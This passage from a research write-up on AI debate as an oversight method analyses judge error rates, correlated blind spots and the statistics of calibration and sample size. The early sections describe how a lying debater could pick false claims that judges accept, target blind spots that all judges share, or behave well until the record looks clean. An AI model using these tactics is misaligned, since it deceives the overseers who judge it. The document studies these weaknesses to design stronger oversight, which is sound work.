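These rates have to hold on the leaf claims that come up in debates, which Alice writes. If she can arrange her argument so that the judge accepts its false leaf claims nine times in ten, β falls to 0.1. With α also at 0.1, the judge's verdicts no longer distinguish true leaf claims from false ones. Bob can't avoid such claims, because he draws at random with weights that depend only on the argument's structure.

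The false alarm rate α needs the same care, because most of a liar's leaf claims may be true, as 63 out of 64 are in the example. Suppose β is 0.9 and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of true claims in honest arguments but only 8.7% in dishonest ones. The honest and dishonest Alice then both lose 10% of their runs. A liar could achieve this by making her true subclaims slightly easier to accept, so an evaluator would have to know α to within about one percentage point on both kinds of argument.

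A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how debate can concentrate a judge's errors. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and its errors were fairly scattered. Then two programs, one honest and one lying, argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was a rule that let the debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, which meant an honest debater could not show a black pixel where an 8 would have been white. Debate made the judge more accurate on average, but a test on random pixels would not have revealed where a liar could still win.

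### Asking several judges

Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. When five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 3, this cuts the number of runs from 20,000 to about 3,400. But each run now needs five verdicts, so the total is still about 17,000 verdicts.

A stricter voting rule saves more. If Alice loses only when all five judges reject her leaf claim, β falls to 0.33, but α falls to 0.0003. An evaluator can then call her a liar after two losses, and about 870 runs, or 4,400 verdicts, are enough.

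Shared mistakes limit these gains. If every judge is wrong on the same 10% of claims, no panel, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time. If each judge is also right on 80% of claims overall, a majority of five is right on 89% instead of 94%. A liar who discovers which claims all the judges get wrong can choose all her false leaf claims from among them, and β is then zero for a panel of any size.

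The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* makes this argument about pieces of evidence, and it applies equally to judges. Finding a blind spot that judges share requires checking whether they are wrong on the same claims, because each judge's own error rate looks the same with or without it. If the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges is 0.01, the average vote of an unlimited panel is no steadier than that of 100 independent judges.

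The post also uses a standard inequality to put an upper bound on how often the majority can be wrong, given the judges' error rate and this correlation. For a very large panel of judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, the bound is just under 2% if the correlation is 0.01 and about 15% if it is 0.1. Estimating the correlation requires a record of past verdicts, and the post warns that a patient debater could behave well until the record looked clean.

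In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a majority over questions instead of judges. They call a problem s-supported if one can replace each question for the judge with s others that bear on the same point, and if the judge's answer to each is very likely to match the truth, whatever the answers to the rest. For example, a debater might cite many separate trials of a drug instead of one, and a majority of the answers would give the argument the stability the protocol needs.

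The condition fails if all the trials used the same faulty instrument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that the property "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", so asking the judge more questions will not establish it. Somebody has to know how the evidence was produced. The judge would also have to recognise when its doubts about several pieces of evidence have a common source, and neither calibration nor resolution on single claims measures that skill.

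### An unknown share of errors

Irving has proposed assuming that the judge may be wrong on a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. This is weaker than assuming the judge is always right. The protocol lets Bob change the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors up to that share. For example, if Alice needs a majority of five studies to support her and Bob may change one answer, she wins with four studies in her favor but loses with three.

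This condition is closely related to fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues note, in discussing a similar assumption, that a result that tolerates errors in any share ε of its subclaims has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. For example, if a result tolerates errors in any 20% of its subclaims, ρ is at most about 5.

It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring the share. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face, but trained debaters could send the judge mostly questions from that 1%. Letting Bob change the answers to any 1% of normal questions guards against this. But a commenter on Irving's proposal objected that the questions relevant to any one claim may make up far less than 1%. Bob could then change all the relevant answers, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

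It is also unclear how to choose ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this bases the safety margin on what developers can tolerate rather than on how often judges are wrong.

### A proof that includes human checking errors

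*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the human error rate in the proof. Its protocol has one AI system and a human checker, with no opposing debater. In the main example, the AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the schedule's requirements, such as no speaker having two talks at once, then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the records.

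If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check of a random requirement finds the fault with a probability of at least 1/J. Let c be the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A faulty schedule then passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − c/J.

The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed for the product of these limits to fall to a chosen level, such as 5%. The organiser then accepts a faulty schedule with probability at most that level, whatever the AI does. If the AI gives an adequate response with probability a, the organiser accepts a sound schedule after n checks with probability at least (a × c)^n.

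For 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. Even if the AI always responds adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is practically zero (0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴). False alarms are again the cause, because one mistaken rejection ends the review. If an evaluator applied this rule to the debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice would have a 95% chance of passing all 190 runs only if the judge wrongly rejected at most about one in 3,700 true claims.

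The guarantees are more useful when each check is likely to find an error. A quick test for the product of two large matrices catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person carries out this test correctly about 99% of the time and that the AI responds adequately 99% of the time. Five tests then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and are guaranteed to accept a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full, which is assumed to be 94% reliable, could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time.

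Zhang and colleagues stress that c must hold after every possible exchange, including those in which an AI gives accurate information in a form that is hard to check. An average success rate does not establish this. They have not measured c for people, but they report simulations in which one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the answers of another, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. If everything else counts as a rejection, β − α was 0.52. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so β − α was −0.07, which could be due to chance. A developer who had measured this judge only on the science questions would have expected it to expose false answers on the harder ones, where it showed no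 such ability.

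## Estimating calibration and resolution from few judgments

The formulas for calibration error and resolution treat the share of true claims in each group as exact. A debate study usually has only a handful of claims per group, so that share depends partly on luck. This makes judges look both worse calibrated and better at separating true claims from false ones than they are.

### How chance inflates both terms

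Take all the claims to which a judge gives the same probability, p. Let q be the share of them that would be true in an endless series, and f the share among the m claims in the study. On average f equals q, but it varies around q with variance q(1 − q)/m. The squared gap between p and f therefore averages

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/m.

The first term is the group's real calibration error. The second comes from chance, and it can't cancel out over many groups because squaring makes deviations in both directions positive. Weighting each group by m/n, its share of the n claims in the study, and adding up gives

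inflation of calibration error = [sum of q(1 − q) over the groups] / n.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge assesses 50 claims, giving 5% to five of them, 15% to another five, and so on up to 95%. The average of q(1 − q) over the ten groups is 0.1675, so the formula gives a calibration error of 10 × 0.1675 / 50, or about 0.03, even though the real value is zero. In the earlier comparison of five judges, the one who overconfidently said 90% and 10% had a calibration error of only 0.01.

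Resolution rises by nearly as much. It equals the variance of the recalibrated answers, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves, and noise in the frequencies adds to that variance. A little comes off again because the base rate in the study, b, moves with the same outcomes:

inflation of resolution = [sum of q(1 − q) over the groups] / n − b(1 − b)/n.

If a judge answers at random, with five claims in each of ten bins and half of all the claims true, the expected measured resolution is (2.5 − 0.25)/50 = 0.045. This is half the resolution of the skilled judges in the five-judge example, who had 0.09. A random judge would reach 0.09 or more in about 4% of such studies.

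The Brier score has no such bias, however few the claims. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the usual formulas overestimate calibration error, underestimate uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. They underestimate resolution when each of a judge's groups is entirely true or entirely false, because q(1 − q) is then zero and only the subtracted term remains.

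The inflation depends on the number of groups as well as the number of claims. Suppose a judge uses only two answers on 50 claims, and 80% of the claims in one group and 20% in the other are true. The judge's calibration error is then inflated by 0.006. A study that compares this judge with one who uses ten different answers will tend to overstate the second judge's resolution and miscalibration.

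Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real errors, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the binned estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *V-ECE* (2026) describes overestimation as typical.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, shows on real data how small samples inflate measured miscalibration. It repeatedly drew subsets from 771 test items and computed the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap averaged 0.263 in subsets of 50 and 0.240 in subsets of 500. Its standard deviation over the draws fell from 0.038 to 0.008, although the second figure understates the sampling variation because subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily. The inflation is modest here because the model was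 badly miscalibrated. When the real gap is large, chance rarely reverses its sign, so most of the noise in an absolute gap averages out.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Since the size of the inflation is known in principle, one can estimate it and take it off. Ferro and Fricker's corrected terms use the quantity

C = [sum over the groups of m × f(1 − f)/(m − 1)] / n,

and are

corrected calibration error = calibration error − C

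corrected resolution = resolution − C + b(1 − b)/(n − 1)

corrected uncertainty = b(1 − b) × n/(n − 1).

The three corrected terms still combine to the same total. The divisor is m − 1 because f(1 − f) in a small group is on average (m − 1)/m times q(1 − q).

These corrections can produce negative estimates of calibration error. Suppose a judge gives 70% to five claims, of which three are true. The uncorrected squared gap is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Subtracting the correction, 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06, leaves −0.05. The true error can't be negative, but for a calibrated judge the estimate must sometimes fall below zero to be right on average. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back part of the bias, so anyone averaging over many judges should keep them.

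The correction also makes the estimates noisier. For the random judge with five claims in each bin, the corrected resolution is 1.25 times the plain resolution, minus 0.057. Its average is zero, as it should be, but its standard deviation rises by a quarter, from about 0.020 to 0.024, and slightly more than half of such studies would produce a negative resolution.

Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be entirely unbiased. One obstacle is that when a group has only one claim, f is 0 or 1 and we can't estimate its variance. The estimator in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) omits such groups, which makes it slightly too low when the judge is miscalibrated on them.

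For calibration error, the correction is usually worth the extra noise. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of bins for the plain estimate, but to the square root of the number of bins for the corrected one. *CHAIN* (2026) scored language model forecasts with several estimators, over 24 combinations of model and dataset. When the models simply stated a probability, the root-mean-square calibration error averaged 20.6 percentage points by the plain formula and 16.7 after the bias correction.

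Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) notes that the same bias makes the plain decomposition too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. The perfectly calibrated judge with ten answers has a true expected Brier score of 0.1675. After recalibration on the 50 claims in the study, the judge's score on those same claims would average 0.134, because each replacement frequency was fitted to the outcomes it is scored on. On new claims the recalibrated answers would average 0.201, worse than the original 0.1675, because the replacements reflect chance variation in the first 50 outcomes. Multiplying f(1 − f) by m/(m − 1) in each group removes the optimism from the 0.134 figure, but the harm on new claims goes away only with more data or fewer groups.

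How far the estimates might be off is a separate matter from their bias. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), which is by Siegert, approximates the variance of each term, with and without the correction, by propagation of uncertainty. This means working out how much a term moves when the underlying frequencies move slightly. If the group sizes are treated as fixed, the variance of the plain calibration error is roughly

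[sum over the groups of 4m(p − f)² × f(1 − f)] / n².

For the judge who said 90% and 10% on a hundred claims, this gives a calibration error of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.008. For the timid judge who said 60% and 40%, the error is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.016. By the same method, the resolution of 0.09 that both judges share has a standard deviation of 0.024. The approximation fails for a judge who looks perfectly calibrated, because p − f is then zero in every group and the formula gives a standard deviation of zero.

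### Letting the outcomes choose the bins

The analyst's choice of bins is another source of error. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* shows that, for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, dividing the scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produces drastically different reliability diagrams. Human judges tend to use round numbers, so moving a boundary slightly can shift many answers into the next bin.

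Its alternative, called CORP, is the isotonic regression introduced earlier, which chooses the groups itself. The procedure is short:

1. Sort the claims by stated probability, and start with each distinct answer as its own group.
2. If a group has a higher share of true claims than the next group up, merge the two.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall as the stated probability rises.

For example, a judge gives six claims probabilities of 20%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and all are true except the first and third. The second claim is true but got a lower probability than the third, which is false, so recalibration merges the two into a group that is half true. The recalibrated answers are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%. The original answers score 0.165, the recalibrated ones 0.083, and a constant answer at the base rate 0.222. The calibration error is therefore 0.082, and the discrimination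 term, which takes the place of resolution, is 0.139.

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) defend the rule in step 3, which denies credit to reversed answers, in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*. They consider it natural to expect events given 60% to happen more often than events given 50%. The rule also limits how closely the fit can follow noise, though it does not remove the bias. Isotonic regression fitted to pure noise behaves on average as if it had 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n groups, which is about 4.5 for 50 claims. A random judge with 50 different answers would thus show a discrimination term of about 3.5 × 0.25 / 50, or 0.018, compared with 0.045 from ten fixed bins.

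CORP includes a consistency band, a check that suits small studies. A computer simulates outcomes as if the judge were calibrated, so that a claim rated 70% comes out true with probability 0.7. It recomputes the curve for each simulation and marks the range that contains 90% of the results. If the judge's actual curve stays within the band, chance alone could explain its distance from the diagonal. The method assumes that the outcomes are independent, or at least interchangeable, which may not hold if several claims come from the same debate.

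A follow-up paper, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers: The triptych*, uses CORP to compare forecasts of solar flares. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a lower (better) Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. The Dublin forecasts had the higher discrimination term, 0.052 against 0.035, but scored worse overall because of their calibration error of 0.034. After recalibration on the same data, the Dublin forecasts would score 0.159 and the Korean ones 0.177. Recalibration could reverse the ranking of two judges in the same way.

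### Measures of sorting alone

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a judge ranks true claims above false ones, and needs no bins. The curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted at every possible probability cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for ranking no better than chance, and below 0.5 for a judge that would do better if its ranking were reversed.

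The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of a judge's probabilities. A judge who says 51% and 49% has the same area as one who says 99% and 1% on the same claims, so the area doesn't measure calibration. It is also a poor basis for paying judges. The triptych paper cites an example in which deliberately wrong probabilities have a higher expected area than the true ones.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, has another measure, d′ (read "d-prime"). It assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of some strength, that the impressions of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge accepts every claim above a cutoff. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. If z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell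 curve, then

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted).

A judge that accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Under the model, if the judge became more reluctant to reject and wrongly rejected only 5% of true claims, it would still reject about 51% of false ones. The difference between the two rejection rates would fall from 0.6 to 0.46, but d′ would stay the same. d′ therefore separates a judge's ability from its willingness to reject, which is useful when a protocol's designer can still move the cutoff.

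The measure depends on the assumption about bell curves, and a few verdicts are not enough to test it. The measure also becomes infinite if the judge accepts every true claim or rejects every false one, which can easily happen with 20 or 30 claims. Researchers commonly add half a claim to each count to keep it finite.

### Measures that fit a line

Yates's covariance decomposition uses the answers without grouping them. Its central quantity is the slope, which is the average answer for true claims minus the average for false ones. The covariance of answers and outcomes equals this slope times b(1 − b), where b is the proportion of claims that are true. Because the slope is a difference between two averages, small samples make it noisy but do not bias it.

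Yates also splits the variance of the answers into two parts. The minimum variance, slope² × b(1 − b), is the variance a judge with the same slope would have if it gave one answer to all true claims and another to all false ones. The rest is excess variance, which comes from differences among the answers to true claims and among the answers to false ones. Merkle and Hartman caution that excess variance is hard to compare between forecasters because it also depends on the covariance.

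Like the covariance, the slope mixes sorting ability with boldness, so a study that reported it alone would reward overconfidence. A fitted calibration line separates the two by running the regression the other way, from answers to outcomes. It usually works on log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p:

log-odds that the claim is true = intercept + slope × log-odds of the judge's answer.

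A calibrated judge has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the answers are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept shows whether the judge leans towards "true" or "false". The line has only two numbers to estimate, so it needs far less data than ten separate bins, but it can't show that a judge is overconfident near 100% and underconfident near 60%. Answers of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to trim them, for example to 1% and 99%, and the slope will depend on the limits chosen.

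The table below applies these measures to the five judges from the earlier comparison. Each verdict is "true" if the stated probability is above 50%. The constant judge decides by tossing a coin.

| Answers to the two groups | CORP discrimination | ROC area | d′ | Yates's slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.36 | 1 |
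| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.12 | 3.42 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.68 | −0.48 | −0.63 |

The fitted slope distinguishes two groups of judges that Murphy's terms could not. Judges who said 60% and 40% had the same calibration error and resolution as those who said 100% and 0%, but the first group has a slope of 3.42 and the second, with answers trimmed to 99% and 1%, has a slope of 0.30.

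### Spiegelhalter's test

A judge's own answers imply what its Brier score should be. If a claim really has probability p of being true, the expected penalty for saying p is p(1 − p). Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, compares the actual Brier score with the average of p(1 − p) and divides the difference by its standard deviation,

√[sum of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²] / n.

The result, z, should lie between about −2 and 2 for a calibrated judge. A large positive value means the judge did worse than its answers implied, which usually indicates overconfidence.

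A small value is only limited evidence of good calibration, because a miscalibrated judge can also produce one. The difference between the actual and the expected score is the average of (y − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the judge's estimate and y is the outcome. Errors on claims rated near 50% therefore barely affect it, and errors in the same direction on either side of 50% offset each other. Suppose a judge says 30% for claims that are true 40% of the time, and equally often says 70% for claims that are true 80% of the time. The judge's estimates are all ten points too low, but the difference will average zero however many claims the test covers.

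### Twenty basketball games

The manual page for *brier*, a command in the statistics program Stata, uses a pundit's forecasts of 20 basketball games as its example. The team won 13 games, and the pundit's forecasts gave it an average 48% chance of winning. The command sorted the games into five groups by forecast. The table adds a few measures calculated from the published figures with the formulas above, and the values one would expect if the pundit had no skill or was perfectly calibrated.

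| Measure | Pundit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.2275 for always saying 65% |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | |
| Calibration error | 0.0461 | about 0.05 if perfectly calibrated |
| Resolution | 0.0875 | about 0.048 with no skill |
| ROC area | 0.879 | 0.5 with no skill |
| d′, converted from the ROC area | 1.65 | 0 with no skill |
| Yates's slope | 0.26 | 0 with no skill |
| Excess variance | 0.0285 | 0 with no scatter |
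| Base rate minus average forecast | 17 points | 0 if calibrated |
| Spiegelhalter's z | −0.63 | between −2 and 2 if calibrated |

Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty combine to give 0.0461 − 0.0875 + 0.2275 = 0.1861, slightly more than the actual score of 0.1828, because forecasts within a group differ. In Stata's interpretation, the square root of the calibration error means that the probabilities could be more than 21 points off. But with only around four games in each group, a perfectly calibrated pundit making the same forecasts would have an expected calibration error of about 0.05. Ferro and Fricker's correction removes roughly 0.04, depending on the exact group sizes. That leaves a calibration error of about 0.01 or less and a resolution of about 0.06.

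The ROC area establishes that the pundit has some skill, but the grouped resolution does not, as a pundit guessing at random would reach a resolution of 0.0875 about one time in ten. There are 13 × 7 = 91 ways to pair a win with a loss, and an area of 0.879 means that the pundit gave the win the higher probability in the equivalent of 80 of them. The probability of doing so well by chance is 0.003. The area detects the skill because it uses the order of the forecasts, while resolution ignores the order of the five groups. Even so, a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the area of about 0.73 to 1, so the pundit's skill could be anywhere from modest to perfect.

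The evidence on calibration is weaker. The 17-point gap between forecasts and wins looks serious, and according to Stata it would be a critical fault if it persisted in more data. But with only 20 games, the 95% range for the gap is about −2 to 36 points. Spiegelhalter's test does not detect miscalibration, but this pundit seems to have understated the team's chances throughout, and errors of that kind tend to cancel out in the test.

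A straight line fitted to the outcomes, using probabilities instead of log-odds, has a slope of 1.35 and an intercept close to zero. This suggests that the pundit should have raised every forecast by about a third. The 95% range for the slope is about 0.4 to 2.3, so the pundit might have been much too timid or much too bold. Vieira's rearrangement of Yates's terms divides the Brier score of 0.183 into 0.072 for forecasts that vary less than the outcomes, 0.082 for imperfect correlation, and 0.029 for the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. The parts add up exactly, but each is as uncertain as the figures used to calculate it.

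Twenty outcomes are therefore enough to show that a fairly good judge does better than guessing, but too few to show whether the judge is calibrated or to reliably rank two judges who both have some skill.

### Which measure to report

Every study should report the Brier score, alongside the score of a constant judge who always states the base rate, because the Brier score needs no bins and has no small-sample bias. The choice of other measures depends on how the evaluator wants to use the judge.

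| Purpose | Measure to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a judge can tell true claims from false ones | ROC area, with a significance test | Needs no bins, counts direction and detects skill in small samples |
| Choose a judge to recalibrate later | ROC area or CORP discrimination | Neither changes if the judge is merely too bold or too timid |
| Let the verdict decide the debate | Shares of true and false claims rejected | False alarms and missed lies have different costs |
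| Set the cutoff for rejecting a claim | d′ and the two rejection shares | Predicts the shares at other cutoffs, if the bell curves fit |
| Find out how to correct the answers | Fitted intercept and slope | Show the direction of the error with only two estimates |
| Pay debaters according to the stated probability | Average answer minus share true, for each kind of claim a debater could recognise | Measures what a debater could win by betting against the judge |
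| Explain a difference between two Brier scores | Corrected calibration error and resolution | The terms add up to the score, and the correction removes most of the bias |

Unlike calibration error, the average gap for paying debaters involves no squaring, so positive and negative chance errors cancel and the estimate is right on average, even for a group of five claims. However, the evaluator has to fix the kinds of claim beforehand, because picking out the largest gap afterwards would bias the estimate upward, as squaring does.

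Analysts can also choose the bins after seeing the outcomes. The triptych paper quotes a review warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not. A study that reports Murphy's terms should therefore fix the bins before looking at the outcomes, use the same ones for every judge, and give the number of claims in each.

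## How many claims and judges a study needs

In its research agenda, UK AISI asks for small trials of oversight methods with human judges, partly to improve the design of later experiments. How much a small trial can reveal depends on the question. Planners usually aim for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, which is called 80% power. In the formulas below, 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 is the number that corresponds to the power.

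### Cheap questions and expensive ones

Suppose a judge accepts a share T of true claims and a share F of false ones, and M is the average of the two. To show that the judge does better than chance, a study needs

[1.96√(2M(1 − M)) + 0.84√(T(1 − T) + F(1 − F))]² / (T − F)²

claims of each kind. For T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, this is (1.386 + 0.475)² / 0.36 = 9.6, so ten true and ten false claims are enough. The formula is an approximation. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, has only 64% power with ten of each, but 81% with twelve.

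Calibration costs much more. If a judge says p and the claims are really true with frequency q, the number of claims needed at that one answer is

[1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)².

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is (0.784 + 0.385)² / 0.01, or 137 claims. For q = 0.9 it is 108.

Resolution also takes many claims to measure precisely. If a judge sorts claims into two equal groups, one 80% true and the other 20% true, the resolution estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.24/√n after n claims. A 95% margin of error of ±0.02 therefore requires (1.96 × 0.24 / 0.02)², or about 550 claims.

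| Question about one judge | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| Does a judge who accepts 80% of true and 20% of false claims have any skill? | 10 true, 10 false |
| The same, for a judge who accepts 65% and 35% | 43 true, 43 false |
| Are claims rated 80% true only 70% of the time? | 137 rated 80% |
| Are they true only 75% of the time? | 528 rated 80% |
| Is resolution 0.09, give or take 0.02? | about 550 |
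| Is resolution 0.09 rather than the 0.0625 of another judge, tested on different claims? | about 1,080 for each judge |

The same difficulty arises in forecasting. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* simulated sets of 250 forecasts with a true resolution of 0.029. The resolution estimates had a standard deviation of 0.008, so their 95% margin of error was more than half the true value.

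In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated how many new patients they would need to test a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. For their chosen precision, they needed 347 patients to measure the area under the ROC curve and 949 to measure the slope of the calibration line. They also simulated studies of 100 patients with a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients given a 90% risk, the observed frequency ranged from about 60% to 100%.

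Recent work on calibration tests has done little to reduce the number of claims a study needs. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that with randomly drawn questions, halving the error in a calibration estimate takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for accuracy. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest meaningful difference between two models at about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy. In simulations in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a test had only about 60% power to detect slight miscalibration with 50,000 observations. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) introduces a test that runs much faster than an established one, but its main version has about the same power.

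### Choosing answers and claims

Wang finds that measuring calibration takes fewer questions if the evaluator chooses which confidence levels to test. Halving the error then takes only four times as many questions. A debate study can get a similar benefit by letting judges choose from only a few probabilities. To detect a ten-point error at each probability from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, a study would need about 1,370 claims per judge. If judges could answer only 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 95%, it would need about 570. Offering fewer options would lower the number further, but merging answers can reduce resolution.

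A study needs claims whose truth is settled, because adding more claims does not correct wrong labels. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, whatever probability the judge gives. Claims that are true 80% of the time will then be labeled true 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time, so a calibrated judge will look overconfident. Measured resolution will also fall, for example from 0.09 to 0.09 × (1 − 2 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.073.

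Using an AI model to label the claims brings a similar risk. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that tests on a model's raw scores can produce false positives even when the model agrees closely with people. The remedy is to have people label some of the items, estimate the model's bias from those labels, and correct for it.

The experimenter should also fix the base rate and report it, because a judge who always answers 50% looks calibrated only on a balanced set. Many debate studies are balanced automatically because they offer two answers, one of them right. Merkle and Hartman note that if the two answers are labelled arbitrarily, the base rate tends towards 50%.

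The base rate matters for skilled judges too. Suppose a judge gives 80% to four fifths of true claims and one fifth of false ones, and 20% to the rest. On a balanced set, this judge is calibrated. Among 100 claims of which only 20 are true, the judge gives 80% to 16 true claims and 16 false ones, so only half the claims rated 80% are true. The Brier score is still 0.16, but a judge who always says 20% would now get the same score. The shares of true and false claims rated 80% have not changed, so they are the safest results to apply from a balanced test to another setting.

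Radiologists use balanced sets for this reason. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* gave 17 readers 500 cases, half of them malignant, to measure discrimination efficiently. A reader's stated probabilities on such a set would be weak evidence of the reader's calibration in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

A study needs both randomly drawn claims and claims selected by debaters, and it should analyse the two sets separately. If claims rated 80% likely to be true are true 80% of the time in the random set but 60% in the selected set, detecting the difference takes 82 claims with that rating in each set.

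### Why a thousand judgments are not a thousand observations

Twenty judges who each assess the same 60 claims produce 1,200 judgments. But a misleading claim may fool most of them, so their errors are not independent. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (judgments per claim − 1) × correlation,

where the correlation describes how far judges tend to be right or wrong on the same claims. If it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,200 judgments are then worth about 1,200 / 6.7 = 179 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 60 / 0.3 = 200.

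The same formula applies to claims from the same argument. If 60 leaf claims come from 12 debates, five from each, and the correlation within a debate is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so one judge's 60 answers provide about as much information as 23 independent answers.

Extra judges can add even less to an estimate of calibration, because judges who all give a claim 80% are scored against the same outcome. If all 20 judges give 80% to the same 12 claims, the study has 240 judgments but only 12 outcomes. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly treat each prompt as one unit when a language model answers it several times, because a test that counts each answer separately can reject a calibrated model.

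Judges also differ from one another, which adds a second kind of clustering. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance for data with both kinds. When every judge assesses every claim, it implies

design effect = claims × judge share + judges × claim share + remaining share.

Suppose 20 judges each assess the same 60 claims, and 5% of the variation in their judgments comes from differences between judges, 30% from differences between claims, and 65% from everything else. The design effect is then 60 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.30 + 0.65 = 9.65, so the 1,200 judgments provide about as much information as 124 independent ones.

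If each judge had a different set of 60 claims, the design effect would drop to 60 × 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.65 = 3.95. But the experimenter would need 1,200 claims with known answers, and a debate about each.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate the trade-off between the number of cases and the number of readers in studies of radiologists reading scans. In their example, a study needs 213 cases with five readers, or 134 with eight, to detect a difference of 0.05 in ROC area between two kinds of scan and generalize the result to other radiologists. If the conclusion applies only to the five readers in the study, 126 cases are enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about radiologists in general.

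### Resampling judges and claims

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. An ordinary bootstrap resamples individual judgments, which ignores the clustering. In the example with a design effect of 9.65, its intervals would be about a third of the correct width. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap accounts for the clustering by resampling claims and judges independently, then using the judgments that the sampled judges made on the sampled claims.

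1. Draw 20 judges at random from the 20 in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 60 claims in the same way. If the experimenter fixed the base rate, draw the true and false claims separately.
3. Keep every judgment by a drawn judge on a drawn claim, counting it again for each repeat.
4. Recalculate the measure, and repeat the whole procedure a few thousand times.

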